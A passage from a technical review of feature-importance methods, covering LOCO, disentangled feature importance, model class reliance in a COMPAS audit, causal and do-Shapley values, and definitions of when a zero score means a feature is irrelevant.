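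Normalising also fails to remove the effect of correlation when the outcome is nonlinear. If the outcome is X1 squared plus noise, raising the correlation between X1 and X2 from 0 to 0.9 lowers ordinary LOCO for X1 from 2 to 0.69 but raises normalised LOCO from 2 to 3.62. Decorrelated LOCO stays at 2.

The learning method also affects the estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome in which one feature had a coefficient of 5 and twenty others had coefficients of −2. With random forests, the estimate of normalised LOCO fell further below its true value as the correlation among the features rose, even though the true relationship was linear. They therefore fit a linear regression first and use the forest only for what the regression leaves unexplained.

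### Uncertainty near zero

All these measures average a squared difference, which makes it hard to construct a reliable confidence interval for a small score. The 2021 paper explains why with a simpler problem, estimating the square of a population mean by squaring the sample mean. Suppose there are 100 observations with a variance of 1. If the true mean is 1, the estimate is roughly normally distributed around 1, with a standard error of 0.2. If the true mean is 0, the estimate averages 0.01, and its distribution is skewed because it can't be negative.

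Neither description fits cases between these two situations. When the true mean is 0.1, the usual 95 percent interval for its square misses the true value about 12 percent of the time. LOCO has the same problem when a feature adds very little, as many features do under strong correlation.

Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. This keeps the interval valid but makes it unnecessarily wide for features that add nothing. Two other groups add random noise or split the data again, with much the same effect. In June 2026, Du and colleagues still described the underlying problem as unsolved.

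### Removing correlated features together

An analyst can also avoid the distortion by removing correlated features together. In the running example, removing both features raises the error by 1, far more than either feature's LOCO score.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest growing the group one feature at a time. The analyst computes LOCO for the feature of interest, adds the feature most correlated with the group, and computes LOCO again, repeating until the group contains every feature. A plot of the scores shows where they rise. Ordinary LOCO never falls as the group grows, apart from estimation error, but the normalised version can, which makes its plot harder to read.

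They demonstrate this with ten features, three of which have pairwise correlations of 0.95. The outcome is 2x₁²x₂² plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are two of those three features. Calculated from its definition, ordinary LOCO is about 16 for either x₁ or x₂ alone and about 343 for the three correlated features together, which is the whole signal. The single-feature score is therefore less than 5 percent of the signal.

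A group score doesn't show which features in the group matter. Researchers deciding whether to use a whole questionnaire or a panel of blood tests may not need to know, because they will collect all of it or none, but someone choosing which of two correlated genes to study does. If the score rises sharply when a feature is added to the group, that feature may duplicate the others or may add information of its own. Computing LOCO for that feature alone helps to distinguish these cases.

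### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du, Wasserman and colleagues accept that LOCO is well suited to choosing features, but they propose Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI) to describe how the predictive signal is spread over correlated measurements, even when several carry the same signal.

The method transforms the features into an equal number of independent ones, computes LOCO for each of these, and passes the scores back to the original features. An original feature receives more of a score the more it changes with the independent feature that earned it. For normal features with covariance matrix Σ, the transformation can be $Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}X$. In the running example, this means that

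$$X_1 = 0.847\,Z_1 + 0.531\,Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.531\,Z_1 + 0.847\,Z_2.$$

The outcome is X1 plus noise, so the LOCO scores of Z1 and Z2 are the squared coefficients in the first equation, 0.718 and 0.282. The score of each original feature is the sum of these two scores, weighted by that feature's own squared coefficients. This gives 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595 for X1 and 0.282 × 0.718 + 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405 for X2.

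These are exactly the error-based Shapley values. A little algebra shows that the two methods agree for any linear outcome with two standardised normal features, whatever the coefficients and the correlation. Here, DFI gives the Shapley values with less computation because it doesn't require training a model on every subset. The objection from Case 4 also applies to DFI, because X2 gets 0.405 even though it isn't in the equation. Du and colleagues intend this, and they warn that a large score does not mean that a feature is indispensable or that a small model should keep it.

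The scores also depend on the choice of transformation. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies. If the analyst uses their common value as Z1 and unrelated noise as Z2, each copy gets credit for the entire signal, and the scores add up to twice the total. With the transformation for normal features, each feature's share approaches half as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues therefore describe DFI as a family of measures and ask analysts to report which transformation they used. An analyst who adopts DFI to avoid choosing a value function still has to justify a similar choice, that of the transformation.

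Du and colleagues applied DFI to 611 samples of HIV-1, with 832 features in 14 groups, to study resistance to the antibody VRC01. The highest scores went to sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites, sites that affect nearby sugars, and the binding sites themselves. These groups are correlated. An earlier analysis of the same data with a different measure also found binding and sugar attachment important, which supports the importance of these groups as a block but does not show which one is responsible. Du and colleagues say that their scores are not evidence that any group is causally necessary.

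### The range over all good models

Many models may predict almost as well as the best one while using a feature to very different degrees, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Fisher and colleagues measure this variation with model class reliance. The analyst picks a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and considers every model in the class whose error is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest permutation importance of the feature among those models.

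For linear models in the running example, with Model A as the reference and a tolerance of 0.05, permutation importance ranges from 0.55 to 4.35 for X1 and from about 0 to 0.45 for X2, measured as a difference in error. No model in this set relies more on X2 than Model B, which is barely within the tolerance. The highest score for X1 comes from 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which gives X1 too much weight and uses X2 to cancel the excess. Because the ranges do not overlap, an analyst can say that every nearly optimal linear model relies more on X1 than on X2, without knowing which one a bank has chosen.

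Correlation widens the range. In this example the upper limit for X2 is ερ/(1 − ρ). At a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 0.05 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.45 for 0.9 and 4.95 for 0.99. Fisher and colleagues also define a version based on conditional permutation importance, which usually gives ranges closer to zero reliance. For X2 that range is always zero, so it would not help someone worried about what a bank's model might be using.

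When the reference is the best possible predictor and the model class is broad enough, a feature's LOCO score is the smallest tolerance at which the set contains a model that does not use that feature. For example, if the tolerance rises to 0.19, the set includes the model 0.9x2, which does not use X1.

Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the program, but they had its violent-offence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained flexible models to predict those scores from age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. The tolerance was 10 percent of the error they had estimated by cross-validation. They then measured reliance with their usual ratio of errors, in which 1 means no reliance:

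| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Retraining without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95 percent interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex therefore raises the error of a good model in this class by at most 56 percent in these data. The ratio of 0.94 means the models trained without race and sex predicted slightly better on new cases. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play no role to a modest role in the COMPAS score, and matter less than the other three features.

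To say this about COMPAS itself, they have to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody can check this assumption without access to the program. In their simulations with linear models, the intervals covered the true reliance when the real relationship was moderately curved, but not when it was strongly curved.

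A more serious limitation for a fairness audit is that the number of prior offences can be a proxy for race. Fisher and colleagues note that arrest rates differ between groups in ways that may not reflect differences in crime. Shuffling race does not change each defendant's prior record, so any influence of race that passes through that record counts towards the other group of features. A program could have a ratio of 1.00 for race and still give Black defendants higher scores on average.

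## When do attributions describe causes in the world?

Suppose a model predicts employees' salaries from age, education and seniority, where age influences education and education influences seniority. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values describe what would happen if an employee earned a degree. The marginal rule gives her the degree but draws her seniority from all employees, so the degree never leads to a promotion. The conditional rule draws her other features from employees who have degrees, which allows for promotions but also shifts her expected age, which earning a degree can't affect.

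A better answer requires a distribution in which the degree affects seniority but not age. To construct one, an analyst has to know which features influence which.

### Letting the other features respond

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put the do-operator into the value function:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

The analyst imagines setting the real features in S to the explained input's values, draws the remaining features from the distribution that would result, and averages the model's output. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same, so the credits still add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Since f is the trained model, these values describe how a real change would affect the prediction, which may differ from how it would affect the outcome.

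Setting a feature can change the prediction in two ways. Suppose the features in S are already set, feature i comes next, and $X_R$ stands for the rest. The direct effect comes from putting $x_i$ into the model while the rest keep the distribution they had:

$$E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr].$$

The indirect effect comes from the response of the rest to $x_i$:

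$$E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr].$$

A feature's credit is the sum of a direct and an indirect share, each averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. Marginal values have no indirect share, because under the marginal rule, fixing one feature does not change the distribution of the others.

### Four graphs that fit the same data

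Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that uses only the second of two features, f(x) = βx2. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of X2 among cases with X1 = x1 is αx1. Four different causal stories produce this same joint distribution:

- **Chain.** X1 influences X2. For instance, the season (X1) influences the temperature (X2), and the model predicts bicycle rentals.
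- **Fork.** X2 influences X1. Now X2 is the season and X1 the temperature, and the model predicts how full a hotel will be.
- **Common cause.** Something unmeasured influences both. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity (X1) and sleep apnoea (X2), and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- **Cycle.** Obesity and sleep apnoea make each other worse.

The Shapley formula needs the values of four sets of features, and three of them are the same in every story. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Once X2 is known it is βx2, whether or not X1 is known too. Only v({1}) is in doubt, and the credits are

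$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 v(\{1\}), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \tfrac12 v(\{1\}).$$

The marginal rule ignores x1 when it draws X2, so v({1}) = 0. The conditional rule gives αβx1. Under the causal rule, v({1}) is β times the value of X2 to expect after someone sets X1 to x1. In the chain this is αβx1, because X2 responds. It is also αβx1 in the cycle, where the two features settle into a new balance. In the fork and with a common cause, it is 0. Changing the thermometer reading doesn't change the season. X1 therefore gets these credits:

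| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | ½αβx1 | ½αβx1 |
| Fork | 0 | ½αβx1 | 0 |
| Common cause | 0 | ½αβx1 | 0 |
| Cycle | 0 | ½αβx1 | ½αβx1 |

Any credit that X1 gets here is indirect, since the model doesn't use it, and all of X2's credit is direct.

Heskes and colleagues also prove, more generally, that causal Shapley values equal marginal ones if hidden common causes account for all the dependence among the features, and equal conditional ones if the features all influence one another. So anyone who reads marginal or conditional values as effects of real changes is assuming a causal structure, usually an implausible one. Rozenfeld, who prefers marginal values to conditional ones, welcomes attempts to add causal information for a similar reason, since calculations without it have their own assumptions built in.

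In the running example, Model A uses only X1, which reverses the roles. If X2 influences X1, setting X2 to 1 at the input (1, 1) raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9, so X2 gets an attribution of 0.45, all of it indirect, and X1 gets 0.55. If X1 influences X2, or if a common cause links them, X2 gets 0 and X1 gets 1. The example assumes that home value has no effect on the outcome, so X2 cannot influence X1, but a table of incomes and home values would not be enough to establish this.

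For Model B, which weights the features equally, the marginal and conditional values are both (0.5, 0.5) at this input. If income influences home value, the causal values are (0.725, 0.275). Income gets 0.5 for its own weight in the model and 0.225 for its influence on home value.

A causal Shapley value is an average over orders, so it poorly predicts the effect of a single change. If X2 did influence X1, raising X2 from 0 to 1 would raise Model A's expected output by 0.9. X2 would get only half of that because in one of the two orders the analyst has already fixed X1. Someone who wants the effect of one change should compute it directly. Even then, the do-operator describes an average over a population. Parafita and colleagues note that explaining why a particular case turned out as it did would require a counterfactual value function, which they leave to future work.

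### The program's inputs or the real features?

Janzing and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with the same operator, because they separated the numbers that go into a program from the real features behind them. Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values follow from this separation, but they decline to make it. They object that a root cause that works only through other features, such as a genetic marker, would get no credit, and that people don't explain events that way. They cite a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. For example, 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, but a day at that temperature gets the same marginal values in both seasons.

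They tested this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Their model, an ensemble of decision trees, used the date, the season and four measures of the weather. For the causal values, they specified that season influences weather and that the weather measures influence one another. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature and were nearly the same for the two days. Causal values also attributed part of the predictions to season, and they differed between the two days.

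This shows that the choice matters in practice, but there is no known right answer to compare the values with. Heskes and colleagues judged the causal explanation more natural and said that user studies should check whether practitioners agree. They also assumed that the features were jointly normal, which can't be true of a season coded as a point on a circle.

Janzing could reply that the two sides are asking different questions. Marginal values don't describe what a real change of season would do, but Janzing and colleagues had set out to explain the algorithm. Janzing has also worked on the other question. He is a co-author of *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022), which introduces do-Shapley values. These use the outcome itself in place of the model's prediction:

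$$v(S) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

He is also the first author of *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), whose measure credits each variable only with the influence it does not inherit from upstream variables. The other side has moved closer too. Bucur (2025), who worked on causal Shapley values with Heskes, recommends the interventional distribution to people who want explanations of the process that generated the data. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about which question users usually have in mind.

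### Crediting root causes first

An analyst can also use causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features are added. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over these restricted orders. The distal version adds every known cause before its effects, while the proximate version adds effects first. The resulting values satisfy all the Shapley axioms except symmetry, which Frye, Rowat and Feige consider too restrictive. For instance, if X1 fully determines X2, an analyst may want to give X1 all the credit. The method works even with very little causal knowledge, such as knowing only that one feature comes before the rest.

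In the chain, X1 always arrives first, so it gets αβx1, twice its causal Shapley value. X2 gets what remains, βx2 − αβx1.

Frye and colleagues applied the distal version to a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. The network was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for always guessing the more common class. Frye and colleagues attribute roughly 3 percent of the accuracy to sex. Some of that credit may have little to do with any influence of sex on people's lives, since the relationship feature includes the value "husband", which directly records sex.

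Restricting the orders doesn't correct for common causes. When a hidden factor drives both features, neither has to come first, so the conditional rule still gives X1 a credit of ½αβx1, although changing X1 would have no effect. Heskes and colleagues show that combining the restricted orders with the do-operator fixes this.

Both asymmetric versions can change when the analyst adds an arrow that has no causal effect. Suppose a network has learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features equals 1. If the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, the average output is ½, and knowing either feature alone leaves it at ½. For a case with output 1, the feature added second gets ½ and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼. If the analyst then draws an arrow from X1 to X2 with a causal strength of zero, the data and the effects of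 interventions stay the same. But X1 is now always added first, so the asymmetric values jump from (¼, ¼) to (0, ½). Causal Shapley values over all orders stay at (¼, ¼). Heskes and colleagues found the same jump when they trained networks on simulated data with different causal strengths.

They still see a use for restricted orders when events happen in sequence, since people often blame the first event. When the order is a guess, the jump is a good reason to avoid restricted orders.

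### When an unrelated feature looks relevant

Causal knowledge can also matter to someone who doesn't plan to change anything. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to test for diabetes. The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simulation,

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (mean 60, standard deviation 25), Y is 1 for the 15 percent of patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10.

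Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so C alone does not help predict Y. But when the glucose reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97 percent if C was 30 and about 1 percent if C was 80, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and learning the value of a collider makes its causes dependent. C is a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

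Conditional Shapley values therefore make large breakfasts look protective. For a patient with G = 130 and C = 80, breakfast gets a value of −0.083. Martin and Haufe call such associations spurious, which is fair if someone concludes that carbohydrates prevent diabetes. But the negative value is correct as a statement about prediction, because learning about the breakfast should lower the doctor's estimate. A LOCO score would rightly show that asking about breakfast improves the test.

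One way to avoid the problem is to credit each feature only for what it predicts on its own, but this misses features that are predictive only in combination, such as the inputs to XOR.

Martin and Haufe's measure, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. It replaces the usual contribution of feature j to a set S with

$$E\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - E\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr],$$

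and averages with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130 by an infusion, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't create a link between them. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if no open path in the graph connects it to the outcome.

The breakfast example separates the measures well. The patient with G = 130 and C = 80 has a predicted probability of 0.011, which is 0.139 below average. Using the best possible predictor as the model, the credits are:

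| Measure | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.083 | −0.056 |
| Causal Shapley value | −0.185 | 0.045 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, causes first | 0 | −0.139 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0 | −0.056 |
| do-Shapley value | 0 | 0 |

The do-Shapley values are zero because neither feature causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values give breakfast even more negative credit than conditional ones do. Martin and Haufe count this negative credit as an error, although a larger breakfast does lower the model's output at a fixed glucose reading. The asymmetric values look sensible here, but Martin and Haufe point out that these values treat intermediate variables inconsistently. X gets credit if it influences the outcome only through M, but none if the outcome influences X only through M.

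The cc-Shapley values add up to −0.056, not the −0.139 that efficiency would require, because the measure treats the feature of interest differently from the others. The values also aren't causal effects. Glucose receives attribution because it is a symptom of diabetes, and lowering it with a drug would not cure the disease.

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and estimated the coefficient of one feature, first alone and then in the context of a second. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed.

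In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Its conditional Shapley values suggested that it lowered the risk, because blood glucose and average blood sugar were colliders, while its cc-Shapley values had the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph to predict the level of one, PKA. On its own, a high level of another protein, PKC, was associated with slightly higher PKA. The conditional values for PKC were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive.

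These results support the claim that cc-Shapley removes the distortion from colliders. In each case, though, the criterion for success was that the cc-Shapley value stayed close to what the feature predicts by itself, and for body mass index the two are equal. The experiments provide less evidence about how well the method credits features that matter only in combination, and crediting those features is the reason to use it over a single-feature measure.

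### Where the graph comes from

All these methods need causal assumptions, and data on the features may not be enough to choose between those assumptions. The four graphs of Heskes and colleagues fit the same joint distribution, so no one could tell them apart even with an unlimited sample of the two features. The algorithm that Martin and Haufe used wouldn't help with the running example, where both features are normal.

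Heskes and colleagues reduce the burden by asking for only a rough causal order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether hidden common causes or mutual influence explain the remaining dependence within each group. This choice can matter as much as the order, because it distinguishes the common-cause row of their example from the cycle row.

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the observed distribution together determine it. Even when the graph is correct, an effect may not be identifiable. Suppose income influences home value, but family wealth, which the bank doesn't record, raises both. The correlation of 0.9 then combines income's effect on home value with the influence of wealth, so the data don't determine how much home value would rise if someone's income rose. The causal Shapley values of Model B depend on that effect,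 so they aren't identifiable either.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable as long as hidden common causes never connect a variable to one of its direct effects, in one step or several. A computer can check this condition quickly, and it always holds when there are no hidden common causes. In simulations with three features and the correct graph, rankings from their most robust estimator had rank correlations between 0.8 and 1 with the true do-Shapley ranking, while rankings from conditional Shapley values had correlations between −0.74 and 0.52.

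Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that all the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. For 20 features, an analyst therefore has to check 20 effects instead of about a million. Parafita and colleagues had previously recommended checking each set of features as the calculation reached it and stopping at the first failure, which could waste hours of work.

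Recent work has also greatly reduced the computation needed for these values. Parafita and colleagues train one model of the whole causal system and use it to estimate every effect. They also avoid repeated work by treating many interventions as equivalent, because once a variable is set, anything that acts only through it no longer matters. Witter and colleagues extend this idea with an algorithm that finds every group of equivalent interventions and computes exact values from one evaluation per group.

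These advances don't help an analyst who has the wrong graph. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, and Witter and colleagues leave the question to future work. Witter and colleagues examined 156 real datasets, none of which came with a known graph, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. When the data didn't determine an arrow's direction, their learning algorithm left it open, and they filled it in automatically. Their accuracy figures measure how well the method computes values for a given graph. For Model A, pointing a single arrow the wrong way would change the credit of X2 from 0 to 0.45.

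### Finding direct causes without a full graph

Someone who only wants to know which features directly cause the outcome can manage with less. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in a model's output when an analyst switches one input from 0 to 1 and holds the others fixed. They prove that this change is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome and for no other features, under four conditions:

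- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities.
- There are no unmeasured variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- The data contain no independence that arises only because causal influences happen to cancel.

The analyst doesn't have to know how the features influence one another. A biologist may be sure that gene activity precedes the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which.

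Model A is an example with continuous features. It is the best predictor, its output responds only to X1, and X1 is the only direct cause. Model B also responds to X2, but it fails the first condition. The diabetes test fails the third condition because glucose is an effect of the disease.

Unmeasured variables are harder to rule out, and they can produce false positives, including suppressors like the patient's breakfast. Such a suppressor is independent of the outcome, so a simple statistical test can remove it. The test does not remove other false positives, which arise through chains of hidden common causes, but Cheng and colleagues found few of these in their experiments.

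They also accept a feature that is a proxy for an unmeasured direct cause. If the bank's file lacked income, the best model would be 0.9x2, and its output would respond to home value. By their standard this result is correct, because home value is a proxy for income. That standard is reasonable for an expert checking whether a model draws on a plausible mechanism. But an applicant who bought a more expensive home because of the attribution would raise her score without becoming any more likely to repay.

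## When does a score of zero mean that a feature is irrelevant?

People often use importance scores to rule features out. A biologist may drop a gene from the next experiment because it scored zero, and an auditor may stop looking for discrimination if sex scores zero. Whether a zero justifies these decisions depends on the measure. In the running example, X2 has a LOCO score of zero but an error-based Shapley value of 0.405, and its permutation importance is zero in Model A and 0.45 in Model B.

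Raskutti and colleagues call their approach to this problem "null importance". They first define what makes a feature irrelevant, then check whether a measure is zero for every irrelevant feature and only for those. They also apply this framework to fairness.

### Five definitions of irrelevance

In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", and $X_{-j}$ is all the features except $X_j$. $R^*$ is the lowest average loss that any model in a chosen class can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest that any model in the class can reach without $X_j$.

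| Definition | $X_j$ is irrelevant if | X2 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every x and some function g | Irrelevant in Model A, relevant in Model B |
| Marginal | $Y \perp X_j$ | Relevant |
| Conditional | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ | Irrelevant |
| Predictive | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | Irrelevant |
| Causal | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = b))$ for all a and b | Irrelevant |

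Only the functional definition depends on which model the bank uses. It also applies to every input, including combinations of values that never occur. A weaker version requires only that the slope of f with respect to the feature be zero at one input, and we can infer little from this about the rest of the function. When Raskutti and colleagues tested a network on images of handwritten zeros, the slopes were close to zero for the images it classified most confidently, so maps of the slopes were nearly blank.

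### Conditions under which the definitions agree

If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, marginal and causal irrelevance coincide. Nothing else can then influence both the feature and the outcome, so the outcomes of people with a given value show what setting that value would do. This does not hold in the banana and migraine example, where a potassium deficiency causes both.

Conditional and predictive irrelevance coincide if the class of models can represent the true distribution of the outcome, with and without the feature, and if only the true distribution minimises the loss. Logarithmic loss meets the second condition, but squared error does not, because any distribution with the correct mean minimises it. Ewald and colleagues give the example of an outcome whose mean is X2 and whose variance depends on X1. The best prediction under squared error is X2, so X1 is predictively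 irrelevant and its LOCO score is zero. But an insurer worried about unusually large losses would want to know X1, because it affects the variance.

A model class that is too simple causes the opposite mistake, a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature. Suppose X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 is its square, and the outcome equals X2. X1 determines X2, so X2 is irrelevant once X1 is known. But if only linear models are allowed, dropping X2 raises the average squared error from 0 to about 0.09, because no straight line in X1 fits the curve.

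Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance are equivalent if the outcome is a noiseless function f(X), f varies smoothly with the feature, and the other features do not determine the feature's value. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that the equivalence still holds with noise that is added to the best prediction and is independent of the features. These results concern the function that generates the outcome. A trained model can use a feature that this function does not depend on, as Model B does.

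If X_j is independent of the other features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The converse can fail, as XOR shows.

### Duplicates, mediators and XOR

Suppose X2 is an exact copy of X1, and both the outcome and the model equal (x1 + x2)/2. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant because the other already determines the outcome, yet the model uses both. With x2 held at 0, raising x1 from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Another model, g(x) = x2, would give the same output for every real case but ignore x1. An engineer who expects one data feed to fail needs to know which of the two models is in use, although someone deciding which feature to stop collecting does not.

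A feature can also be a cause of the outcome and still be irrelevant once the other features are known. Suppose that a firm's salaries depend only on seniority, and that a degree raises seniority. Among employees with the same seniority, education adds no information about salary, so its LOCO score is zero, even though earning a degree would raise an employee's pay. The zero is good evidence that the payroll department doesn't need to record degrees, but it is very little help to an employee deciding whether to get one.

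If the outcome is the XOR of two independent features, as in the earlier example, X1 is marginally irrelevant but determines the outcome once X2 is known. X1 is also causally irrelevant by the definition in the table, since half of all outcomes are 1 whether X1 is set to 0 or to 1. Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless list XOR features as causally relevant in their simulation, which contradicts both their definition and their result about random assignment. Their intuition is reasonable, because changing X1 would reverse the outcome in every case. The definition doesn't capture this because it depends only on the distribution of outcomes across the population, where the reversals cancel.

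### What a zero guarantees

LOCO has the simplest guarantee. It is defined as $R^*_{-j} - R^*$, so it is zero exactly when dropping the feature does not reduce accuracy, for the chosen loss and class of models. A zero implies conditional irrelevance only under the extra conditions on the loss and the models.

Researchers disagree about whether permutation importance can detect conditional association. Ewald and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for this purpose, and they link it to marginal association only under strong independence assumptions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the permutation importance of the best possible predictor is zero exactly when the feature is conditionally irrelevant, provided that the noise is additive and no feature is an exact function of the others. The best predictor does not depend on a conditionally irrelevant feature, so shuffling that feature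 does not change its predictions.

Both sides have a point because they are describing different models. Model A is the best predictor, so its score of zero for X2 is correct. Model B predicts almost as well but gives X2 a positive score. Ewald and colleagues found the same problem in a linear model trained on 7,000 simulated cases. Two of the features were nearly identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but the fitted model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. The two parts cancelled on the original cases but not when the analysts shuffled one feature, so both features looked important. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect such terms to vanish as the training data grow, but this is of little help to an analyst with one model and a fixed data set.

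A zero from shuffling can mislead too, because a poor model may ignore a useful feature, as the shoe-size model ignored income.

An error-based Shapley value of zero reliably indicates that a feature is irrelevant, but a positive value doesn't show that the feature is needed. The Shapley value is an average of how much the feature reduces the best predictor's error when added to different sets of other features. Adding a feature can't raise that error, so the average can be zero only if every reduction is zero. A positive value is harder to interpret. In the chain from *MinShap*, only the last of three features affects the outcome directly. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1, the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so X1 and X2 get credit even though X3 alone predicts the outcome equally well.

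Shapley values for a single prediction lack this protection, because learning a feature's value can move the expected output up or down. Suppose f(x) = x1(1 + x2), where the features are independent and have mean 0, and the input to explain is (1, −2), where the output is −1. If X1 is added first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1. If it is added after X2, it lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. The Shapley value of X1 is the average of these two contributions, which is 0, and the Shapley value of X2 is −1. But resetting X1 to its mean would change the output from −1 to 0.

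Raskutti and colleagues point out that causal Shapley values can cancel in the same way, and they know of no evidence on how often this happens in practice. In this example, the cancellation happens only when x2 is exactly −2 (or when x1 is 0, the mean of X1). Averaging absolute Shapley values over many cases would therefore show that the model uses X1, so cancellation is mainly a danger for someone who reads a single explanation.

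*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logical definition, in which a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. One of the paper's classifiers outputs x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantee this, so x3 is irrelevant. But if the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley formula gives x3 a value of 1/8, because learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output when x1 is unknown.

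They also found classifiers in which a logically relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero, and concluded that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation. That conclusion is too broad. The 1/8 is a correct average of what x3 reveals when different subsets of the other features are known. It is a poor guide to which feature values determined this prediction, and choosing between marginal and conditional draws would not improve it, because the two are the same when features are independent.

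### Replacing the average with a minimum

MinShap, the method that the paper of that name introduces, keeps the contributions in the error-based Shapley formula but takes the smallest one instead of their average:

$$\min_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In the chain, this gives 0 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3. In the running example, the scores are 0.19 and 0, the same as for LOCO.

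These zeros identify dispensable features only if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The paper calls this condition null monotonicity. It fails for XOR, where neither feature helps alone, so both get a MinShap score of zero even though predicting the outcome requires both.

The paper derives the condition from two assumptions. The outcome must not influence any feature, and the data must contain no independence beyond what the causal graph implies, which excludes XOR. But the proof does not account for colliders among the features. Suppose that X2 = X1 + U and Y = U, where X1 and U are independent with variance 1. X1 is independent of Y, so its MinShap score is zero. If the data include U, this score is harmless because X1 adds nothing once U is known. If U was not recorded, X1 and X2 together predict Y perfectly, and dropping X1 would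 leave half of Y's variance unexplained when the variables are normal. X1 is then a suppressor, like the breakfast in the diabetes test. The guarantee therefore holds only if the data include common causes such as U.

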